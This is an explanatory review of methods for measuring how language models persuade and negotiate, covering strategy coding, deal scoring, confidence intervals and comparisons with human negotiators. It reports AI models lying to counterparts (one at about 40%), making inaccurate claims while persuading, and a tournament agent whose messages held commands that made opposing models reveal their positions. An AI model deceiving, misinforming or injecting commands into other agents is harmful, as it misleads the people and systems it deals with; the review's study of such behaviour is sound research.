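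Resemblance is still worth measuring if the model's job is to play a realistic customer, for example in staff training. The evaluator then needs a baseline, because a distance can't be negative and sampling noise tends to push it up. Randomly splitting the human disputes in half and measuring the distance between the halves shows how large a distance can arise by chance.

### Quality, variety and adaptation

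None of these scores distinguishes a strong appeal from a weak one, so some evaluators ask an LLM judge to grade quality. A rubric in *CoSToM* (2026) gives 0 for hostility or for failing to address the persuasive goal, 0.5 for canned slogans, and 0.8 for logical justifications or clear emotional appeals. A score of 1 requires a highly compelling argument that fits the listener's concerns and uses "advanced techniques" such as emotional storytelling. A model can gain marks for telling a story because the rubric's writers assumed that stories persuade, so an evaluator can't use the grades as evidence for that assumption.

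*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) includes two kinds of prompt for a judge. With the first, the judge sees an analysis of an argument's strategies, then rates how persuasive the argument is from 1 to 10. With the second, the judge predicts how strongly a particular reader agreed with the claim after reading the argument, from 1 to 7. The prediction is more useful because researchers can compare it with the reader's actual answer.

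Two papers give some reason to distrust direct grades. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites an earlier study in which models' persuasiveness scores correlated poorly with people's judgments. *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 did well on many negotiation tasks but had trouble with subjective assessments.

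Variety is easier to measure. The evaluator can count how many of the four appeals a model used at least once, although longer conversations give it more chances to use them. A model could get full marks with one crowded sentence, like the buyer's line about the crying nephew and the seller's twelve years in trade. Using all four appeals also may not help with a seller who wants proof and needs to see a screenshot. Cheng and You instead measured how similar a model's successive messages were in meaning. Larger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on. Cheng and You interpret this as a sign of strategic adaptation, but a model that wandered off the subject would also produce dissimilar messages.

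A measure of adaptation should account for what the model was responding to. If an evaluator only checks whether the model's next turn after each refusal uses a different appeal, the measure can credit the weaker reply. Suppose the buyer has argued from the listing and the seller replies that the listing never mentioned Bryant. Sending a screenshot is a better answer than bringing up the nephew, but only bringing up the nephew would count as adapting, because the screenshot is another logical appeal.

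Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, track offers instead of appeals. Their models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. Another model reads each negotiator's written reasoning and extracts what it believes the other side wants. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each new offer:

concession toward the counterpart = Σ max(0, d_f × Δ_f)

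own gain = (1/*K*) × Σ sign(θ_k) × Δ_k

The first formula sums over the terms mentioned in the reasoning. For each term *f*, d_f is +1 if the negotiator believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if the negotiator believes the other side wants less, and Δ_f is the change since the negotiator's previous offer. The second formula covers the *K* terms that matter most to the negotiator itself, and the sign of θ_k shows which direction it prefers. A strategic offer should score above zero on both. For example, a seller in the jersey dispute might offer an apology and ask for the bad review to be removed in return.

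Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they would ask for. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. So a model can score well on a measure of adaptation without getting a better deal.

### Scoring the deal

A model's points are the value of its deal under the scenario's payoffs. They measure bargaining success, which may have little to do with persuasion. For example, the agent that won the most in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament put commands in its messages that made opposing models reveal their bargaining positions. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, the final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much each side valued each term.

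Joint gain is what both sides together gain over their fallbacks. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark adapted from business-school exercises, define it as follows, where *u* is what the deal is worth to each side and *b* is that side's fallback:

joint gain = (u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂)

A side's share is its own gain divided by the joint gain, and efficiency is the joint gain divided by the largest one possible in that scenario. In the jersey dispute, using the invented dollar values from earlier, a $60 refund with the buyer's review removed leaves the buyer $25 better off than no deal and the seller $15 better off. The joint gain is $40, the maximum, and the buyer's share is 62.5%. A $40 refund with the review left up gains the buyer $10 and the seller $5. Both sides gain less, but the buyer's share rises to 67%, so an evaluator who reports only shares would rate the second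 deal as better for the buyer.

Joint gain doesn't measure fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) checks how often agreements come close to the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. A Claude model came close 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%. But the two models reached deals that were both efficient and reasonably even at almost the same rate, 8.5% and 8.1%.

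The counterpart rates its satisfaction in a questionnaire after the talks. Vaccaro and colleagues used the Subjective Value Inventory, published by Jared Curhan, Hillary Elfenbein and Heng Xu in 2006, which asks negotiators about their experience. A model can earn a high rating by giving in. When the counterpart is also a model, the ratings may mostly reflect whether the two sides reached a deal. In the tournament's multi-issue negotiations, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points overall, but only about 0.25 among negotiations that ended in agreement.

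Belief change is the listener's rating of a claim after the conversation minus the rating before it. Of all these scores it comes closest to measuring persuasion, but it depends heavily on the listener. Cheng and You used models as listeners, which rated claims from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). One message from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points on average and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Mistral-7B may agree with much of what it reads, since a far smaller Llama model also moved it by 1.21. Comparing that 1.21 with DeepSeek-R1's 0.23 would make the small model look five times as persuasive, even though DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B further.

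Listeners who already strongly agree can't move any higher on the agreement scale, so Gong and colleagues left out people with extreme starting views. People may also change their answers just because they are asked twice. Researchers can estimate this effect from a control group that reads something irrelevant, then subtract it.

### Counting the talks that fail

The agreement rate is the share of disputes that end in a deal. A model can reach 100% by accepting every offer, so Zhang and colleagues report separately how often models agree when no price could benefit both sides.

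Points and agreement rates need combining, because a tough negotiator may win more per deal and lose more deals. Suppose model A wins 70 points when it reaches agreement but does so only half the time. Model B wins 55 and agrees nine times in ten. Both have a fallback of 20 points. Then:

expected points = agreement rate × points per deal + impasse rate × fallback

- Model A: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45
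- Model B: 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 20 = 51.5

B does better overall, although averaging only completed deals would put A 15 points ahead. Scoring each impasse as zero would give A 35 and B 49.5, which exaggerates B's lead by treating the fallback as worthless. If the fallback is worth more than 36.25 points, A comes out ahead because impasses lower its score less.

Real models can switch ranks in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations, where the fallback is worth zero, GLM-5.1 captured 72.1% of the available value in the deals it made and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69.9%. But GLM-5.1 closed 95.1% of the feasible deals and Claude closed 99.3%, so across all feasible deals they captured 68.6% and 69.4% of the value. The 95% intervals for these value figures extend about 1.5 points either way and overlap, so neither ordering is certain. The tournament gives a clearer case, because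 its warmer agents got less from each deal but earned more points overall in the multi-issue negotiations.

### Why one composite number hides a choice

Combining everything into one score requires someone to decide how much each part counts. Vaccaro and colleagues ranked agents on both points won and the counterpart's satisfaction. The agent that extracted its opponents' positions came first on points but in the bottom 4% on satisfaction, which badly hurt its overall ranking.

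Suppose an evaluator scores agents by averaging their percentile ranks on points and satisfaction. One agent ranks at about 100 on points and 4 on satisfaction, and a more ordinary agent ranks at 60 on both. With equal weights, the ordinary agent wins, 60 to 52. If points count for 70%, the other agent wins, 71 to 60. The order changes when the weight on points passes about 58%. The evaluator can't determine the right weight from the transcripts. A company that expects to deal with the same customers again has good reason to weight satisfaction more heavily than someone selling a single used car does. Readers can apply their own weights only if the report gives the points and satisfaction scores separately.

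A useful report would therefore include:

- the full strategy profile, with the number of sentences and the labelling rules behind it
- the agreement rate, separately for disputes where a deal could and could not benefit both sides
- points per deal, the fallback and expected points
- joint gain as a share of the maximum, and how the two sides divided it
- the counterpart's satisfaction and any change in belief, with a note of who the counterpart was

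Zhu and colleagues also publish measures of behaviour that a ranking by points would not show, such as how often models lie. As measured by an LLM judge, models from xAI lied at single-digit or low double-digit rates, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 40%.

### How uncertain the scores are

Each score also needs a margin of error. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating such margins, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

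Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every average. For a yes-or-no result such as agreement, the standard error is usually √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of disputes. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate. If a model settles 140 of 200 disputes, its agreement rate is 70%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the interval is roughly 64% to 76%.

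This assumes 200 independent disputes. Suppose instead that the evaluator ran ten scenarios 20 times each, and that the model always settled in seven of them and never in the other three. The repeats then add almost no information about how it would do in a new scenario. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error:

(clustered error)² = (usual error)² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Each s is the score of one dispute, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different disputes from the same scenario, counting each pair in both orders. When disputes in one scenario tend to have similar outcomes, the sum is positive and the error grows. In this example, the error rises to 14.5 points, and the interval runs from about 42% to 98%. On a real reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. In tournaments, results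 from the same negotiator are also related, so Vaccaro and colleagues clustered by pair and by individual negotiator.

Adding scenarios therefore usually helps more than repeating old ones. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across test items. Running each item twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats can bring the total cut to at most two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

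If two models face the same scenarios, the evaluator can subtract one's score from the other's in each scenario and average the differences. This removes much of the noise caused by differences in scenario difficulty. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is up to half lower than it would be if the scores were treated as unrelated.

Small samples need different formulas for confidence intervals. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 test items, and that clustered intervals were also too narrow when data were scarce. If a model settles all 20 of its disputes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

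Strategy profiles need intervals as well. For the logical appeals at the start of this section, the Wilson intervals are about 18% to 45% for model A and 20% to 64% for model B, so B's higher rate could easily be due to chance. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat sentences from the same conversation as independent.

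## How models' strategies compare with people's in negotiations and disputes

A model's strategy profile is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model gives reasons in 40% of its sentences, it may argue unusually often, or people in the same dispute might do the same. Researchers have therefore compared models' strategies with people's, mainly in Diplomacy and in the jersey dispute. None of these comparisons measures all four appeals. Li and colleagues come closest by grouping tactics under ethos, logos and pathos, but they have no label for stories. The comparisons based on KODIS classify moves by interests, rights and power instead.

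### What successful Diplomacy players write

Li and colleagues first studied people, and their main data are 4,000 games from webDiplomacy, a website for playing Diplomacy. The site's administrator picked games with several experienced and reliable players, so the human baseline is probably better than average. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labeled the messages for eight tactics.

To check the labels, three of the researchers coded 128 messages from another set of games, and their average agreement was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1. Qwen3-8B agreed with them moderately well, and better than did the crowd workers who had first labelled those messages. But AC1 tends to be high for rare labels, and apologies, compliments and personal thoughts are rare in these games.

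The measure of success is the change in the number of supply centres a player holds over a game year. Supply centres are the 34 places on the map that support armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. The table gives each tactic's correlation with that yearly change, and then its coefficient in a regression that includes all eight tactics and the length of the player's messages.

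| Appeal | Tactic | What it covers | Correlation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Game move | Plans and goals for a move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Ethos | Sharing information | News about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Logos | Reasoning | Justifying moves or guessing at future ones | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Pathos | Rapport | Building trust and understanding | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Pathos | Apologies | Regret about past moves | 0.18 | 0.00 |
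| Pathos | Compliments | Praise for the other player | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Pathos | Personal thoughts | The speaker's opinions and feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Pathos | Reassurance | Support for the other player's position | 0.15 | −0.25 |

All the correlations are positive and statistically significant but small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the differences in yearly gains. Some of that may just reflect how much players wrote, since those who wrote more sentences used more of every tactic.

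When the regression controls for length, discussing moves and building rapport still go with larger gains, while reasoning, sharing information and reassurance go with smaller ones. These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that ethos and logos work best and that players were sceptical of pathos. Reasoning is the only logos tactic, and its coefficient is negative. Rapport, a pathos tactic, has the second-largest positive coefficient (their text gives a higher value, 0.51). The two ethos tactics have coefficients with opposite signs. Combining the tactics into the three classical appeals would have hidden the main pattern in the data.

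The negative coefficient for reasoning doesn't show that giving reasons loses territory, either, because players tend to use the tactics together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. The direction of causation is also unclear. A player who is about to attack has to tell allies where to move, so talk about moves may be a sign of a strong position as much as a cause of one.

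A classifier that used the tactics was about 61% accurate at predicting whether a player would gain centres, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also talked more than losers in a similar position. Among players who held five centres, winners averaged about 20 tactics or messages a year and losers about 12.5. Li and colleagues call these figures tactics in one place and messages in another.

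### Small models in the same games

Li and colleagues compared models with people by taking 1,000 rounds of talks from the human games and having a model write one player's reply to the latest message. The prompt contained the board, the previous orders, the conversation so far and an instruction to get the other player to make moves that would help the model's own position. This comparison is fairer than most because the model and the person it replaced had the same board and the same partner.

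The three models were small. Two were versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, one of them trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the third was Magistral, with 24 billion. Magistral's profile was closest to people's, and the profile of the Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was furthest, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three had trouble matching people on reassurance and personal thoughts.

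The printed examples show the difference more clearly than the distances do. People joked, teased, hedged and went back on old agreements. One wrote, "as long as they die, I'm content." The models mostly wrote confident, courteous messages about strengthening the alliance.

Length may account for part of the distance, because a player who spreads the same tactics over more sentences gets a lower score for each.

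When Li and colleagues trained the models on 18,420 messages that people had sent before gaining centres, all three models' strategies became more like people's, particularly in rapport, compliments and apologies. The cosine distance changed by 2.2% for the Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and by 0.7% for Magistral, which was already closer to people. The models still differed from people in their use of reassurance and personal thoughts. That may not matter much to a model's success, since neither strategy was associated with larger gains once the regression controlled for length.

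Counting words instead of tactics gave less consistent results. After the training, the ordinary Llama's use of words linked to ethos and logos moved closer to people's, but Magistral's moved slightly further away on both. The other Llama used ethos words at about twice the human rate before and after the training.

None of the models went on to play a game, and the distances say little about today's leading models, which are far more capable.

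### Four models in the jersey dispute

Kwon and colleagues compared whole conversations, with the same model on both sides of the KODIS dispute. They tried to rule out personality as an explanation for any differences. The people in their sample had answered a questionnaire on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). The researchers drew each model's profile from the same distribution as the people's and wrote it into the prompt as 15 adjectives, three for each trait, with "very" or "a bit" to adjust the strength.

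This makes the models resemble the people as a group, but the two aren't equivalent. An adjective in a prompt tells a model to behave a certain way, and the model may overdo it, whereas a questionnaire describes how someone already tends to behave.

| | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds | 5.5 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
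| Walk-aways | 13% | 22% | 18% | 53% | 0% |
| Average difference between the two sides' scores | 33.9 | 19.6 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| Average anger (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Strategy gap | – | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 |

To calculate the strategy gap, Kwon and colleagues first measured how much the mix of interests, rights and power moves differed between pairs of human disputes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average was 0.127, so people differ a good deal from one another. The researchers then did the same for pairs of one human and one model dispute. The gap is the distance between the two averages, and a small gap means that the model's disputes differ from people's about as much as people's differ from each other.

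By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was by far the closest to people. It also divided the points about as unevenly as people did, but it never walked away, and its anger differed most from people's. GPT-4.1 was the closest to people in how much anger it showed and in how far the two speakers picked up each other's wording. It also had the shortest disputes of the four models, although the paper's text says Claude's were the shortest.

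Kwon and colleagues suggest that Gemini's small difference in scores may mean its deals were overly balanced. The difference may instead be small because the average counts each walk-away as a tie. If it does, the difference in the disputes that Gemini settled was about 29 points, which isn't especially balanced.

All four models scored higher for anger than people did. Claude scored highest, which is odd because it was also the one model that always settled. Perhaps anger has less effect on a copy of Claude than on a person. But the anger scores look doubtful. They came from an automatic classifier, and Kwon and colleagues print one Claude dialogue with the score for each message. A buyer's message that begins "I appreciate you offering to remove your review" and then politely asks for an apology gets 0.87 out of 1. That score may reflect the subject, a damaging review, more than the tone.

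Human disputes also varied more than simulated ones in how anger rose and fell. Some of that variety is probably lost whenever one model plays every buyer and seller, even if the prompt uses different adjectives to describe them.

Neither KODIS comparison counts appeals, so the only evidence they offer about them is in the dialogues they print. In the dialogue from Kwon and colleagues, Claude's buyer appeals to pity by mentioning the sick nephew twice. In the Claude dialogue from *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, the buyer never mentions him and argues instead about the listing and its own reputation. Neither buyer tells a story or offers a credential. Both disputes end in the same deal, in which both reviews come down, the seller apologises, and the buyer gets no refund and doesn't apologise. Two dialogues can't establish a tendency, but coding the other simulated disputes with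 the four labels would show whether Claude's appeals to pity affected what it won.

### Facts first or offers first

Models differ quite clearly from people in the order of their moves, which a profile leaves out. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* ran the KODIS dispute 500 times with GPT-4o mini and 250 times each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and tracked how the moves changed from the start of a dispute to the end.

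People usually started with the facts, such as what the listing had promised. They then talked less about facts and more about each side's needs, and made more offers and concessions. Most of the models opened with offers and began conceding early. Claude was again the closest to people, starting with facts and moving on to needs and concessions. Gemini made offers throughout, with frequent threats and accusations, and GPT-4o mini appealed to rules and fairness at a steady rate.

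The models' prompt could explain this more simply than the paper's interpretation, which is that models are transactional and adapt less than people. The prompt tells the models that whenever they reject an offer they must propose a trade-off, with "at least one compromise or concession". It also requires them to negotiate over at least three issues, and it includes sample dialogues. In addition, the paper describes the models as free to make a formal offer at any turn. People in KODIS had to exchange eight messages first, which left them little to do until then except argue about the listing.

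These differences in the set-up could explain much of the models' haste, but not why Claude behaved differently from the other two, since all three had the same instructions.

The models also differed in how they reacted to their counterparts. The paper defines escalation as answering a non-competitive turn with a competitive one, such as answering a question with a threat. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude rarely did and usually answered competitive turns more calmly. People sometimes escalated and sometimes responded calmly. All three models answered cooperation with cooperation more consistently than people did. Claude's restraint is hard to reconcile with the high anger score that the same version received in the other study, which is another reason to doubt the anger classifier.

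#### Personality and role

Agreeableness significantly predicted how many points the models won, whereas no personality trait did so for people. With each one-unit rise in agreeableness, GPT-4o mini won 4.4 fewer points, Gemini 4.5 fewer and Claude 2.5 fewer. This fits the suspicion that a model treats "agreeable" as an instruction to make concessions.

However, the human estimate is imprecise. If the trait scales are comparable, the data from people are consistent with an effect about as large as Claude's, but seem to rule out the larger ones. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and their counterparts were more likely to accept one, a pattern mostly absent in models.

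Whether a negotiator was the buyer or the seller affected scores far more than personality did. With personality held constant, GPT-4o mini scored about 34 points more as a seller than as a buyer, while Claude scored about 24 points more as a buyer than as a seller. Human buyers scored only about six points more than human sellers. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o mini and Claude in only one role would have badly misjudged how well both negotiate.

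### Expressing anger and appealing to pity

Anger scores can easily pass for a measure of emotional appeals, although a speaker who is only venting isn't making one.

Anger and appeals to pity sometimes appear separately in Claude's dialogue in the study by Kwon and colleagues. The seller's first message denies having promised a particular player's jersey and demands that the buyer remove the review. It scores 0.98 for anger and doesn't appeal to pity. Later the buyer writes that it can't afford to lose the money because the jersey was for a terminally ill nephew. This message is the clearest appeal to pity in the conversation, and it scores 0.30 for anger.

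Expressed emotion is still worth measuring because it is closely related to how people feel about a dispute afterwards. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to score the emotions in 2,025 KODIS disputes between people. For each message, GPT-4o divided a total weight of 1 among anger, joy, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and neutral. The researchers averaged these weights over the conversation and used the averages to predict four of the ratings each participant gave afterwards, including ratings of the process and the relationship.

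The emotions explained more than 40% of the variance in some of these ratings, meaning that predictions based on the emotions had over 40% less squared error than guessing the average rating for everyone. They explained the most variance in buyers' ratings of the process and the relationship. The average across all four ratings and both roles was about 27%.

Rakshit and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of ordinary negotiations, in which anger explained about 5% of the variance in satisfaction. They attribute the difference partly to disputes being more emotional and partly to better labelling. Their own comparison suggests that labelling accounts for much of the difference. The older emotion model from the negotiation research explained only 11% of the variance on average when they applied it to the disputes. It labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as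 joy, for example.

A bad deal may cause both angry language and low satisfaction ratings, so a link between the two doesn't show that emotional language determines how satisfied people are. The emotion scores are also averaged over the whole conversation, so they include the thanks after a settlement and the insults before a walk-away. Among disputes in the top quarter for self-reported frustration, 33% ended in impasse, compared with 6% in the bottom quarter. The emotion scores may therefore predict satisfaction partly because they reflect whether the two sides reached a deal.

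Sellers who went on to settle showed more compassion from the start, and buyers tended to respond with compassion too. A message such as "I'm sorry to hear that" expresses a feeling, but it may also soften the listener. By the test used for the invented refund dispute, that would make it an emotional appeal. Coders could reasonably disagree about how to classify it, so a codebook needs a rule for sympathy as well as one for anger.

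Even perfectly accurate emotion labels would be a poor substitute for coding appeals. When a buyer in KODIS wrote "This is for my nephew that's sick", GPT-4o's top label was fear. That label may fairly describe the buyer's state of mind, but it doesn't record that the buyer was asking for pity.

### Warm agents, ruthless agents and impasse

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition for negotiating agents that provides the largest body of evidence on tone. Including the preliminary round, 451 agents designed by 278 people from more than 40 countries took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. The researchers measured the value each agent claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, the counterpart's satisfaction and the number of turns.

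GPT-4.5 rated every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. The researchers then estimated how each outcome changed with the two ratings.

Across all negotiations, warmer agents scored higher on every measure of value because they reached more deals, which more than made up for the weaker terms they got in multi-issue contracts. They also left their counterparts more satisfied. Among completed deals, warmth did not significantly affect the value created. Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal but reached impasse more often.

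MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in the journal PNAS, describes one ruthless agent, "The Art of the Deal", that was prompted to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away without a deal, so it claimed little value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well with instructions to build rapport above all, and then to use whatever it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal.

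Vaccaro and colleagues also found in the transcripts that warmer agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching deals. Most sentences of this kind make none of the four appeals. For example, "Thank you for being flexible" and "What matters most to you?" give no reason or credential and tell no story. A profile limited to the four appeals could therefore miss much of what made the warm agents different.

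Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended in impasse. Two sides that are far apart take longer to find out that they can't agree, so the length itself may not have caused the impasses.

The results for warmth are also correlations, because nobody assigned warm or cold prompts at random. People who thought to write a warm prompt may have written a better one in other ways. According to MIT Sloan, the overall winner, an agent called NegoMate, owed much of its success to preparation. Its prompt told it to analyse its role, rank the issues and set a walk-away point before each negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent with the most points in multi-issue talks prepared in much the same way and hid its reasoning from its counterparts, who still rated it second-highest for satisfaction. A coder who read only the messages would miss this preparation.

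Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A customer with no realistic way to dispute a payment is in that position. A company could therefore find that a cold agent wins more from such customers, without contradicting the tournament's results.

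It is also unclear whether people would react as the agents did. In a validation study, AI agents' satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with people's ratings, a clear relationship that still leaves about two thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

#### The instruction or the model

Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so it couldn't show whether a better model matters more than a better prompt. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a smaller experiment that tested, among other things, whether stronger models would have an advantage. For a week, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a classified-ads marketplace for employees in the company's San Francisco office.

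In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, the quality of the model apparently mattered more than the tone it was told to take. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that some employees told their agents to be polite and others told them to bargain aggressively. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold, how much the seller earned or how much the buyer paid.

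This doesn't necessarily conflict with the competition's results. A moderate effect of tone could easily go undetected in 186 deals, while the competition's 180,098 negotiations can reveal even a slight one. The employees also chose the tone, and their choices may have depended on what they were trading and how much they cared about the price. A ruthless prompt may do more damage in a tournament, where its designer can push it to extremes, than in an office where agents trade on behalf of colleagues.

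## Whether the coded appeals explain who gets persuaded

Coding appeals would be most useful if it showed which models can change people's minds. The argument that it does is that people respond to reasons, feelings, trusted sources and stories, so a model that uses more of these, or uses them better, should be more persuasive.

The correlations from Diplomacy, the negotiation competition and PersuasionForGood don't test that argument, because nobody had assigned the strategies at random.

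### How a resistant listener distorts the count

Longer conversations contain more of every appeal and give the listener more time to change their mind or become more resistant. The topic matters too, because a buyer with a screenshot of the listing has more reasons to give and also a better case. The listener's resistance is harder to account for because it changes what the speaker writes. A buyer may give one reason to a seller who agrees to a refund immediately, but six to one who keeps refusing.

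Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 buyers ask for refunds:

| | Buyer gave few reasons | Buyer gave many reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive sellers who gave way | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Resistant sellers who gave way | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All sellers who gave way | 34 of 50 (68%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Giving many reasons raises the success rate by ten points with both kinds of seller, but buyers who gave many reasons did much worse overall because most of them faced resistant sellers. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that giving many reasons lowers the success rate. Controlling for resistance would fix this, but the evaluator can infer resistance only from the seller's replies in the transcript, which the buyer's reasons have already influenced.

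Random assignment avoids the problem. If chance decides which strategy each listener meets, resistant listeners should turn up about equally often under every strategy.

### Eight strategies, assigned by chance

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In these, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

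The researchers randomised eight prompting strategies, including storytelling and an information prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two others were moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judgement. For comparison, a basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could.

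The information prompt worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The researchers' combined estimate of its advantage was 2.29 points (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75). No other strategy, including storytelling, beat the basic prompt by more than 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Most of the persuasion therefore did not depend on giving the model a special strategy.

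Telling models to use facts did make them more persuasive, which supports one version of the argument for coding. But the experiment randomised instructions, and an instruction changes many features of a conversation at once. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than ten with the other prompts. The information prompt's advantage could come from the kind of appeal or from the amount of material.

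Hackenburg and colleagues favour the number of claims as the explanation for persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The average correlation was 0.77, but with so few prompts its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Another of their results suggests that claims are only part of the explanation. They trained a reward model, a program that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. On open models this added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about a third of a point.

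They also trained models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. If those dialogues had succeeded because of what the model wrote, imitating them should have made the models more persuasive. The training added just 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. Perhaps many of the dialogues succeeded because the listener was easy to persuade, or perhaps the models learned the dialogues' style but not what made them persuasive.

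#### The cost in accuracy

An automatic fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A coder who labels each claim as a logical appeal will still score the model higher in conversations where it misinforms people more.

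### The same instruction in newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. In the second experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the share of participants who took the model's side:

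| Model | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the basic prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The standard errors range from about 2 to 5 points, so the gains for Claude and Grok are weak evidence that the information prompt helped them. Their gains in the first experiment were below one point. The drop for GPT is better supported, because GPT-4.1 also fell from 17.1 to 12.7 in the first experiment.

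An evaluator therefore can't assume an appeal that works for one model will work for another. A single ranking of models by persuasiveness is also doubtful if changing one instruction can move a model from first to last.

Chen and colleagues then coded 4,790 of the conversations. They had GPT-5 mini look for strategies that might explain why some models and prompts did better, which produced a list of ten. GPT-5.2 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A research assistant checked 100 conversations, and the assistant's ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.2's on all ten strategies, though agreement was lower on some.

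Calls to action, such as telling the listener to sign a petition, had the strongest association with attitude change. Each extra point on the calls-to-action rating was associated with 0.38 points more change on a five-point attitude scale. Challenging or rebutting the listener was associated with 0.33 points less change. Using sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association (0.007).

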